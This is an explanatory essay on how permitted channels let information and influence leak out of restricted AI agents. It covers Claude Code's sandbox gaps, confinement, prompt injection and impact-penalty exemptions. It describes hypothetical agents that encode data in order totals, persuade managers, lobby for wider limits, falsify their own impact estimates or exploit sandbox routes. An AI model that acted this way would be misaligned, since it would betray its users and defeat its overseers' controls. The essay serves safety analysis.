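# Authorized high-impact channels as leakage routes in restricted agents

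## What restricted agents are still allowed to do

A restricted agent is an AI system that acts through tools, under deliberate limits on what it may change or reach. The limits always have gaps, because an agent that could affect nothing would be useless. An authorized channel is a gap that the designers leave open on purpose, such as a tool the agent may call or a sum it may spend. The rule that leaves it open is called an exemption. Leakage occurs when information or influence passes through the channel beyond what the designers meant to allow. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1970s.

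A present-day agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. To act, the model writes a request to use a tool, software around the model carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for agents, mentions coding assistants that run commands and rewrite source files, agents that browse the web and operate desktop applications, and others that trade in financial markets or handle online orders. Its test agents have only one tool, which runs a single command per turn in the computer's shell, the text interface for starting programs. Reading a file, installing software and contacting an outside service all go through the shell, so the number of tools an agent has indicates very little about what it can do.

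### Two kinds of restriction

One kind of restriction is part of the agent's goal. The designer scores the agent on its task and subtracts a penalty for changing the world, so the agent maximizes something like *U* − *λR*, where *U* is the task score, *R* the measured impact and *λ* the weight on impact. The formula for *R*, called an impact measure, compares the world with a baseline, such as what would have happened if nobody had ever switched the agent on. The penalty doesn't physically prevent the agent from doing anything. The designer is relying on large side effects to increase the penalty by more than they increase the task score.

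An agent can't do useful work without having an impact. Good advice changes what its reader does next, and an impact penalty that counted this change would favor advice nobody acts on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes the easiest solution, which is to exclude the contents of the agent's output message from the penalty. The penalty then discourages influence by every other route, but the message is under no low-impact requirement and, according to the paper, "can still be very dangerous".

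The other kind of restriction limits the agent's access, whatever its goal. An operating system or network filter blocks anything outside a set boundary. Here too, a boundary with no exceptions would stop the agent from doing its job. A coding agent has to write files and eventually needs a software library from an external server, so the developer allows access to a directory and then to a host. These exemptions are usually entries on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, tools or commands with everything else refused, whereas a penalty exempts a class of effects by leaving it out of the formula.

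### A real boundary: Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and it commonly runs on a developer's own machine. It comes with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the shell commands the agent runs. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the defaults that then apply:

| Kind of access | What a sandboxed command gets by default |
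|---|---|
| Writing files | The working directory, a temporary directory for that user, and any directories the user has added |
| Reading files | Most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys |
| Network | No direct route out; a proxy checks each host against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty |
| Environment variables | Everything Claude Code itself has, including any secrets stored there |

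These defaults allow broad reading but almost no network access, so a stored key is protected mostly by the lack of anywhere to send it. Each domain the user adds weakens that protection for everything a command can read, including files the user never considered. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any setup with outbound network access can still leak data the agent can read. Even if the user adds no domains, the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the company that hosts the model, with or without a sandbox.

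An empty list of allowed hosts doesn't always block network access. In the ordinary manual mode, when a command tries to reach an unlisted host, the user gets a prompt and can allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, a second model reviews the hosts along with the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the connection goes through unless the user has denied that host or someone has locked the list.

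The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web run outside it, under permission rules that Claude Code checks before each call. The sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the page-fetching tool, and a sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands does not hide it from the file-reading tool. Local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent extra tools) and hooks (commands the user sets to run automatically at certain points) run with the user's full access. Users can also exempt particular shell commands, and unless they disable the option, Claude can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. To restrict all of these together, a developer has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

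Where the sandbox applies, it is more reliable than the permission rules. Claude Code checks a command's text before the command runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. Anthropic points out that the sandbox therefore still restricts an allowed command that does more than its name suggests.

### Permission and authority

Commands that do more than their names suggest are one example of the gap between a program's permission and its authority. These standard terms come from *Robust Composition* (2006), by the computer scientist Mark Miller. Permission covers the actions a program may perform on things it can directly access. Authority covers all the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

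In his example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the computer's password file. Another program, Bob, does not, but he may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests into the file, then Bob has the authority to write to it, although a table of permissions would show that he cannot. Bob's authority depends on Alice's behavior as much as on permissions. If Alice were reprogrammed to ignore him, he would lose that authority even though no permissions had changed.

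Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, opened a mailing-list thread about the two words, and the replies contain some everyday examples. Alan Karp describes a web server where only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. The server shows the file's contents to anyone who requests the page, so someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the owner could safely keep secrets in it. Rob Meijer describes a car lent to a friend so that he can drive his pregnant wife to the hospital. The friend can also drive it into the canal, because the lender has no technical means of restricting its use to that trip.

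Programs are routinely given far more authority than they need. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the ordinary operating systems of their day, it could do everything its user could, so it could have searched the user's email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that programmers grant excess authority because it makes things work.

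One would like to compute authority before granting anything. Miller shows why this is awkward. Checking current permissions is trivial but unsafe, since it misses Bob's indirect route. Working out exactly what authority Bob will end up with is intractable, since the answer depends on how every program along the way behaves. What remains is to overestimate. Write *EA* for the authority a program will eventually have, *TA* for the estimate one gets by following every permitted path and assuming the worst of every program on it, and *BA* for the estimate that also uses what one knows about how some of those programs behave. Then

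*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*.

Both estimates are safe because neither will miss a route that exists. *TA* is easy to compute but flags many harmless arrangements. *BA* flags fewer, and Miller prefers it. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for these notions and their bounds. But *BA* requires a reliable account of how the intermediary behaves. This is feasible for a twenty-line program that forwards only numbers and much harder for a language model that reads arbitrary text, so anyone assessing an agent tends to fall back on *TA*.

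Permission to write a text file can be enough to get around a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from changing the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and extensions, even in directories where commands may otherwise write. Anthropic explains that a command that could edit those files could grant itself permissions or add a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.

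### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is the classic treatment of leakage through necessary channels. Lampson imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns and that the customer has no reason to trust. Access controls can already keep the service away from the customer's other files. The confinement problem is to stop it from passing the data it legitimately received to the service's owner. Lampson also notes that a service that computes badly produces wrong answers, while one that leaks generally leaves no sign, and this applies just as well to agents.

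He sorts the routes into three groups. Storage channels are places that the service can write and another program can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. Less obviously, if the system forbids one program to write a file while another is reading it, whether the file is open can signal a one or a zero. Covert channels are features that nobody intended for communication. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a program running alongside can read the message from the slowdown.

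Legitimate channels matter most for restricted agents, and Lampson's example is a service's bill. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill, so the service can encode the customer's data in it. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it is much harder. A bill that can show any of *N* amounts carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A bill in whole cents from $0.00 to $10.23 has 1,024 possible values, so it can carry ten bits, enough to identify one name on a list of a thousand.

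Forbidding the service to call any other program would be sufficient for confinement, but Lampson dismisses this as "quite impractical" because the ban would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can also leak. He proposes instead that any program the service calls must be either trusted or confined as well, and that the customer must determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels, a rule he calls masking. Masking works well for the bill. The vendor publishes its rates and the customer computes the price, which the service cannot change, though it may refuse the job. Where enforcement is too burdensome, a customer willing to tolerate some leakage can accept a limit on the capacity of the covert channels.

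Masking depends on the customer being able to work out the right output in advance. This is possible when the output is a price, but mostly not when it is an agent's reply to an email. A user who could specify the reply beforehand would have little need for the agent to write it.

### Information and influence

Lampson's problem is about who learns what information. An agent can also use its channels to influence what people and other programs do, and limits that control the flow of information can fail completely to control this influence.

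In a hypothetical example that later sections return to, an office uses an agent to keep it supplied. The agent reads the purchasing inbox, places orders on one approved supplier's website, sends messages to staff, and may spend up to $500 a week. An access boundary blocks everything else. The office could instead have used a penalty that lowers the agent's score for any departure from what would have happened without the agent, exempting orders within the budget.

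An agent that is allowed to place orders can leak information through the order form. An order total in whole cents up to $500 can take about 50,000 values, so it can carry nearly 16 bits, much as a program's bill could leak a customer's data in Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem". The delivery-note field can hold several paragraphs of somebody's email. The office could prevent most of this leakage by using fixed wording for the note and rounding the totals.

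Sending fewer bits does not necessarily reduce an agent's influence. Suppose the agent tells the office manager that an invoice from the landlord is genuine and due today. Only the manager has access to the bank account, but if the manager pays on the agent's word, the agent has had authority over the account exactly as Bob had authority over the password file. A one-bit reply of "yes" to the manager's question would have the same effect. The $500 limit does not prevent this payment, because the money does not come out of the agent's budget. The agent could also leak a serious amount of information with almost no influence, by copying the whole inbox into delivery notes that nobody at the supplier ever acts on.

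None of this requires the agent to have bad intentions, because outsiders can direct it through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that it follows as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This is called indirect prompt injection, since the attacker never touches the system itself. Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database handle instructions and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C doubts that the same fix will ever be available. Success rates vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of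 19.6 percent across 19 models, with individual models between 3.2 and 41.9 percent, though several of those models were small or already old. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports much lower figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5, with no successes in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0 percent after fifteen attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. David C advises planning for the worst case, which he takes to be an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. For the purchasing agent, that means assuming that any stranger who knows the office's email address can fill in the order form and write to the staff.

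## The case for exempting one channel from an impact penalty

If the office restricts its purchasing agent with a penalty instead of an access boundary, the penalty formula has to include the exemption. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worked out how to do this for far more powerful systems in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. A very powerful AI with the goal of filtering spam might shut down the internet to do so. A list of everything the AI must not do would have to grow with its power, so Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to penalize every large change and then exempt the few that people want. They think this is feasible because people can describe a benefit they want much more precisely than all the harms they want to avoid.

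### The penalty and its baseline

They write the penalized score as

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

with *μ* in place of *λ*. They give *u*, the task score, an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that no feat on the task, however spectacular, can outweigh an enormous impact.

The baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't. The formula only uses probabilities conditional on *X* or ¬*X*, so ¬*X* can be as unlikely as the designers like. The AI also sits in a sealed room so that outsiders can't see whether it is on, since that knowledge alone would change what they do. The room isn't meant to contain the AI.

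*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) compares this baseline, in which the AI was never switched on, with two others. If impact is measured against the world as it was at the start, the AI has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If it is measured against the AI doing nothing from now on, the baseline for a self-driving car halfway round a bend is a crash. The never-switched-on baseline avoids both problems but gives the AI a reason to undo its own past effects, even when undoing them does harm. For example, a purchasing agent might cancel an order that the staff had come to depend on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that comparison with inaction has remained the usual approach.

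It is harder to say what counts as a change. Every action rearranges atoms, and the differences spread. Some of them even matter a great deal without being anyone's doing in a useful sense: an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter might tip a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this, because nobody could have predicted it, so they compare probabilities rather than outcomes. They describe each possible world *w* by a list *V_w* of the values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world. Then

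*R* = max over *w* of |*P*(*V_w* | *X*) − *P*(*V_w* | ¬*X*)|.

The penalty is based on the largest gap, across all possible lists, between a list's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The hope is that with so many quantities on the list, the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The penalty has to deter the AI before it takes over, because afterwards it could set all the quantities to whatever values it liked.

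The formula can understate large changes because, with billions of quantities, the probability spreads over so many lists that each one gets almost none. If the AI moved the world from one set of a billion equally likely lists to a different billion, *R* would be one billionth. The maximum therefore works well against an AI that steers the world into one particular state, but badly against one that causes varied chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein offer this formula only as one option, alongside measures of how informative it is to know that the AI was on, or how easily a later investigator could detect that it had been. Naiff and Goel restate the measure as the expected size of the largest change in any single quantity, which avoids the dilution. The argument about exemptions is the same for all these measures.

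### Why turning the penalty down may not work

An exemption would be unnecessary if designers could find the right penalty weight, *μ*. They would start with a *μ* so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the designers might lower *μ* through a million harmless steps and find that the next one takes the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

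Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the AI has three options:

| Option | *u* | *R* | *U* at *μ* = 3 | *U* at *μ* = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

At *μ* = 3 the AI does nothing, and at 2.8 it carries out the drastic plan. Lower weights favor the drastic plan even more. The AI doesn't choose the modest plan at any weight, because the drastic one yields more task score per unit of impact.

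Their main objection is that there may be no useful low-impact action. Even the news that an AI had acted might spread and affect AI research, economic policy and philosophy. If no such action exists, the AI will either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the weight of the impact penalty.

Naiff and Goel still call this an open problem, and add that the people lowering *μ* might not notice that they had left the safe range, because the AI could foresee long-term effects that they couldn't. A reader of Armstrong's earlier blog post *Reduced impact AI* raised the worse possibility that an AI that expects the weight to keep falling has a reason to wait until the penalty is almost nothing. Armstrong thought he could prevent that with other methods. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that automatically adjusts the weight after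 observed losses so that the rate of bad outcomes settles at a level the user chooses, but this helps only with losses that people can survive and count.

### The unsafe output channel

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore leave the penalty high and exempt only the contents of a message *O* that the AI sends. They call this an unsafe output channel.

The exemption needs a comparison between two worlds in which the same message went out, one with the AI on and one with it off. If the AI is off, though, nobody sends anything, and the second world doesn't exist. So the designers attach a second source, which types a random message whenever the AI fails to start. It will almost never produce a sensible sentence. That doesn't matter, because the formula only requires every message to have some probability above zero. The penalty then becomes

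*R* = max over *w* of |*P*(*V_w* | *X*, *O*) − *P*(*V_w* | ¬*X*, *O*)|.

Readers would respond to the text in the same way in both worlds the penalty compares, so the effects of their response cancel out. The penalty counts only what the AI brings about by another route, such as copying itself to a machine outside the room. In Lampson's terms, it covers covert channels but exempts a legitimate one, like the bill a service sends its customer.

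*Reduced impact AI* uses the same construction in a story about a comet, where an AI supplies the coordinates for aiming a laser on the moon. If the AI never starts, random fluctuations in a gas produce the message instead. Daniel Dewey pointed out that someone who saw correct coordinates come out of the machine would conclude that the AI had come on after all, perhaps because of a stray cosmic ray, and then the baseline would no longer be a world without the AI. Armstrong fixes this by stipulating that the gas produced the message. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* objected that the chance of noise producing a given 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹, so meddling aliens are a likely explanation by comparison. An AI that keeps its impact low relative to a world with meddling aliens might not keep it low in ours. The commenter suggested making the messages very short.

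Armstrong and Levinstein claim only to have confined the risk to the message. Armstrong is blunter in his replies to readers, where he calls the channel the only unsafe part of the system. His post describes the result as an AI with "no back channels" rather than a reduced-impact AI.

One reader asked what this adds to an ordinary sealed box with a single cable coming out. Armstrong admitted that for the moment it adds very little. Another reader gave a better answer. A box is a fixed obstacle, so it becomes less effective as the AI inside becomes more capable, and the AI might find ways out through sound, radio waves or physics that its builders don't know. Under a penalty, the AI has a reason to avoid every route except the exempt one, and greater ability makes it better at this, so the exemption is most attractive for very capable AIs, which a box is least likely to contain.

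That answer assumes that the AI computes *R* honestly and well. It calculates this penalty from its own estimates of what would happen with and without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the AI could modify the part of itself that makes those estimates, especially if its programmers carelessly defined the estimates as whatever comes out of a certain box. Naiff and Goel think an AI has a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with its own reward. An AI that falsifies its estimated impact gets a better score and can also go on pursuing its goals in the real world.

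### What the exemption lets through

An example shows how much the exemption leaves out. Suppose one message, *o*₂, causes a political upheaval with probability 0.9, whoever sends it, and no other message causes one. The AI always sends *o*₂, while the random source sends it with probability 0.001. For simplicity, the only quantity on the list is whether the upheaval happens.

Without the exemption, the upheaval has probability 0.9 if the AI is on and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 if it is off, so

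*R* = 0.9 − 0.0009 = 0.8991.

With the exemption, both sides assume that *o*₂ went out. The upheaval then has probability 0.9 on both, and *R* = 0.

The penalty still applies to everything else. If the AI also paid someone to stir up trouble, and this raised the probability of upheaval from 0.9 to 0.95, the conditioned *R* would be 0.05, so the AI would be penalized for the increase but not for the original 0.9. The AI could also cause the upheaval without aiming to. If *o*₂ scored 0.81 on the task and a harmless message scored 0.80, the AI would send *o*₂, since the penalty no longer distinguishes them.

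The purchasing office would have the same problem if it exempted the agent's messages to staff. A manager who pays a false invoice because of the agent's message would also have paid it if a random source had typed the same words, so the payment adds nothing to *R*.

In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong suggests a compromise of penalizing effects through the channel at a lower rate instead of exempting them. At a tenth of the full rate, *o*₂ would add 0.08991 to *R*. This is enough to change the choice between 0.81 and 0.80 if *μ* is above about 0.11, but it also penalizes good messages that have large effects and gives the designers a second weight to tune.

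Another approach keeps the channel and tries to make its messages safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The first is rewarded only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system later checks it against the facts. Otherwise it gets no reward, whatever its readers do, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. However, it predicts what would happen if nobody had read the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits were affected by published forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 on its own earned 7.8 once the public had read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts that nobody read, but not for the published ones.

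The second oracle picks its answer from a short list of answers that its users have good reason to think are safe. This limits how much information the oracle can convey, but its answer can still have a large effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. For example, a stock tip can come true because investors heard it.

### Conditioning on an announced success

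Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a narrower exemption, for a result instead of a message. They first replace the random source with something that can write sensibly, perhaps a person or a chatbot, so a coherent message is no longer evidence that the AI was on. But the AI can then keep its impact low by perfectly imitating the stand-in, which makes it no more useful than the stand-in.

To get more out of it, they exempt an announcement *A* that the advice was good. In their example the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random pick takes its place. The owners announce *A* if the chosen stock outperforms all the others. A random pick manages this one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the worlds in which *A* happened:

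*R* = max over *w* of |*P*(*V_w* | *X*, *A*) − *P*(*V_w* | ¬*X*, *A*)|.

The AI can make success as likely as it is able to without incurring a penalty, but the world in which it succeeds has to look like one in which a lucky guess succeeded. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", since it makes likely something that could have happened anyway. They condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. The announcement would be dangerous as a goal, because an AI can bring one about in many ways that have nothing to do with good advice.

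This improves on exempting the message, but only when there are ordinary, harmless ways to succeed. In the *o*₂ example, suppose the stand-in is equally likely to send any of a thousand messages, ten of which always lead to success. One of the ten is *o*₂ and the other nine are harmless. Among the stand-in's successes, the upheaval has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An AI that sends *o*₂ raises this to 0.9, so *R* = 0.81, whereas sending one of the harmless nine gives *R* = 0.09. The penalty is now lower for the harmless messages. If *o*₂ were the only message that worked, however, all of the stand-in's successes would also involve *o*₂, and *R* for sending it would be back to 0.

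The penalty also protects less as success gets rarer. If the stand-in causes some harm with probability *h* and succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of that harm given success can be as high as *h*/*p*. When *p* is 1/1,000, a one-in-a-million harm can thus become a one-in-a-thousand harm, and the penalty would treat this as normal.

Armstrong gave a similar warning when he first proposed the idea in *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015). The stand-in there is a simulated human brain with three weeks to think and a 0.1 percent chance of giving advice that earns its owners ten million dollars. He would not use the method for successes less likely than about 1 in 10,000, because odd events begin to dominate. He also notes that a more ambitious goal gives the AI more room to hide an impact of its own. A commenter observed that the brain's luckiest advice could well involve a market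 crash from which the owners happened to profit.

### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong wrote in 2015 that exempting an output channel "feels like cheating". His alternative has no exempt message. In the example, an asteroid is approaching, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies the right *x* and *y* coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the planet is a very large impact, so the designers use two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob.

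Alice's task is to output the correct *x*, and Bob's is to output the correct *y*. Alice's goal, including her penalty, applies only to worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies a good *y*, so the laser misses and a correct *x* changes almost nothing. She therefore gives the correct *x*. Bob reasons the same way about *y*, and because both are in fact on, the laser hits.

Suppose that each coordinate has a thousand possible settings and is set at random when its AI is off. With Bob off, Alice's correct *x* raises the probability of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand, an impact of 0.000999. Bob's impact, calculated with Alice off, is the same. Together they raise the probability to nearly 1. Neither penalty covers this joint effect, and the design is deliberately built to exploit that gap.

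The approach seems to need a task that splits in two, and one of Armstrong's readers found a way to split even a yes-or-no question. The method adds an unimportant second question that AIs can answer and people can't, with yes and no equally likely. Bob answers the second question, and Alice reports whether the answers to the two questions differ. Each report alone looks like a coin flip, but together they give the answer to the first question.

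Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles, Alice and Bob, that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. Although every five-bit message is safe by itself, the oracles could each send half of a dangerous ten-bit message if both would gain from it. Alice has no such motive as long as she is indifferent to every world in which Bob's half arrives, but the argument that the pair is safe fails if her indifference is even slightly imperfect.

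Even with perfect indifference, Alice must not find out that Bob is on. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the design breaks down, and the behavior of both becomes undefined, if the two are robots that can move around and meet. Each would have to act as if the other were off while looking straight at it, and would need increasingly complicated explanations for what it saw. In *The president didn't die* (2015), Armstrong describes a related case in which an AI is built to believe that the president has died, whatever the evidence. The AI first has to assume a conspiracy to hide the death, then a bigger conspiracy each time it fails to find one, and finally that the laws of physics are wrong.

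The coordinates themselves also pose a problem. Replying to Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that if people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe system that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" *x* might be one that affects the world through an unintended mechanism.

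To let the two AIs act more freely, Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each one form a general concept of low impact from the worlds where the other is off, then apply it in the worlds where the other is on. An AI might, for instance, build this concept into a subagent that goes out and aims the laser. If *X* means that Alice is on, Bob could arrive at the rule "if ¬*X*, nothing happens, if *X*, a nuclear war starts". This rule passes every test of low impact in the worlds where Alice is off but is catastrophic in the actual world, where she is on.

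The rule is obviously contrived, but Armstrong and Levinstein admit that they have no easy way to exclude contrived rules. They compare the difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a thing is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so the evidence alone doesn't determine which word to use in predictions. Dangerous rules can also look natural. In *The president didn't die*, an AI behaves well on the assumption that the president dies on April 1. The vice president is a warmonger, so one of the AI's good rules is to launch a coup if he takes office. Under the assumption, that rule is equivalent to launching a coup on April 2, which would be terrible if the president is alive.

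Armstrong attempted a repair in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015). The AI would have to define its subagent's goal using only events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. He wasn't sure the idea was sound, and the discussion under the post raised what might be a fatal flaw, which is that the limit would allow a hundredfold increase in the chance of nuclear war. The remedy suggested there was to reduce the factor to two and exempt one event, an announcement a week later that the asteroid had missed, even though the design was meant to do without an exemption.

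## The case that such exemptions cannot be kept narrow

Armstrong and Levinstein exempted a message from the penalty, and later an announcement that the message had been good advice. For most tasks, the natural exemption is the result. People assign tasks for their consequences, so the penalty should presumably ignore whatever follows from completing them. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why it is hard to exempt these consequences without also allowing the effects that the penalty was meant to prevent.

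### Pink cars and broken eggs

In the entry's main example, an AI must paint all cars pink. If the penalty counts every consequence of the AI's actions, it includes people noticing that their cars are pink, which gives the AI a reason to obscure their vision. Under the same penalty, an AI that cured cancer could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. If the designers instead exempt everything that follows from the cars being pink, the AI may use paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, because their later spread also follows from the paint job.

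The designers want to exempt the noticing and count the replication as impact. The obvious difference is that people don't mind the first and would hate the second, but an AI can use that difference only if it knows what people value. An impact measure was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary, on the theory that "large" is much easier to define than "bad".

Arbital considers a rule that doesn't mention values: exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. People would notice almost any pink paint, so the rule exempts their noticing it, but hardly any paint replicates, so the rule doesn't exempt replication. But nobody has said how to count the "ways" of doing a task, and the rule works badly when the typical consequences are harmful. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radioactivity as it can, rather than the typical amount. The purchasing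 office would have similar trouble if it exempted the consequences of a delivered order, because these include a supply contract that renews every year as well as the staff having paper to print on.

Another option is to exempt nothing and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for necessary damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette with one that breaks a vase because it is on the shortest path across a room. Both effects are irreversible, and the penalty counts both. With a suitable penalty weight, the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the eggs, but the few seconds saved don't justify breaking the vase.

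This works only for results that the designer rewards, and the reward usually leaves out the reasons for doing the task. In another of their examples, an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its success, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back.

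Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, its safety is part of the baseline. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to clean up. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized at once for the vase that the wind will knock over. Closing the door would save the vase but would not reduce the robot's penalty.

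Lindner and colleagues call offsetting an unsolved problem and suggest using a causal graph, a map of what causes what. The agent could undo any of its effects except those the graph shows to be consequences of the goal. This would stop the agent from hiding the pink cars, but also from halting the nanomachines, which are just as much a consequence of the paint job.

Their example of a chemical plant shows why measuring size alone isn't enough. The plant's AI maximizes production and is penalized for the mass of its waste. If one reaction gives off ten tons of oxygen and another gives off one ton of poison for the same output, the AI chooses the poison. Raising the penalty per ton eventually shuts the plant down, but it never makes the AI prefer the oxygen.

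### Pressure on the boundary

Arbital argues that an agent has a reason to look for loopholes in an exemption, which makes a badly drawn one more of a problem. When a penalty rules out the agent's best plan, the new best plan is often a similar one that happens not to count as an impact. A more capable agent can consider more plans, so it is more likely to find such a plan.

The agent can also try to influence the people who grant the exemptions. If operators can declare certain consequences permissible, an AI that plans across several tasks benefits when they permit more, even by mistake, or when they give it tasks with less impact. Arbital's remedy is an AI with no preference about what its operators exempt, but the entry doesn't explain how to build one. An exempt message makes this problem worse, because the agent can use it to ask for further exemptions. The purchasing agent could send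 the manager a persuasive case for raising the $500 limit, and the penalty would ignore the effects of that message.

If telling good consequences from bad ones does require human values, Arbital's fallback is to use the measure to decide what to show the operators. The AI would list every large effect of its plan in order of size, and the operators would choose which to allow. For a cancer cure, they might allow patients to feel healthier and a larger population to use more resources, then tell the AI to minimize all other effects. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

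When operators approve large effects from a list, the measure only has to find those effects, not judge them. But it still has to find all of them, including any that the AI would benefit from leaving off the list, and the operators have to understand what they are approving.

### A learned list of permitted changes

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, proposed in 2018 that an agent could learn a whitelist of permitted changes from examples. His agent divides the world into objects and estimates the probability that each one is a chair, a phone, a computer and so on. It is penalized in proportion to how much an action shifts these probabilities, unless the change is on the whitelist. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so allowing the agent to turn shards into a vase does not allow it to break a vase.

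He tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each at most five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent completed every level without breaking any when its object recognition was reasonably accurate, but failed up to ten levels when its recognition was noisier.

A whitelist can handle the pink cars by including a car turning into a pink car but not air turning into nanomachines, so the AI would incur a penalty for the replication. The choice of examples and categories still depends on human values. A missing entry makes the agent somewhat less useful but doesn't make it dangerous, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden effects.

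Turner described several ways the method could fail:

- Some damage doesn't change what an object is. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the drive is still a drive. An agent that works with text could do most of its harm this way, since an email that contains the whole inbox is still an email.
- The agent also pays when other people change things, so it has a reason to stop them. The cheapest solution might be to lock everything in protective storage. A reader suggested counting only changes that wouldn't have happened without the agent, but this requires a baseline, with all the problems that baselines have.
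- A sufficiently slow change looks like noise in the agent's observations, which the penalty discounts.
- The agent's categories may change. If it comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles, removing the tiles no longer counts as changing the floor.

Another reader doubted that the agent would generalize correctly from its examples. An agent that has seen a few tiles change color should infer that it may paint any tile any color, but the same inference would be disastrous in an agent controlling traffic lights. Turner wanted the agent to propose additions to the list and to be indifferent to whether people approved them, much as Arbital's remedy requires.

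### Penalizing changes in ability

A penalty can avoid lists of permitted changes altogether by measuring what the agent is able to do. Krakovna and colleagues took this approach with relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world. If *R*(*x*; *y*) is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, then the deviation of the current state *s* from the baseline *b* is the average of

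max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

over all states *y*. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

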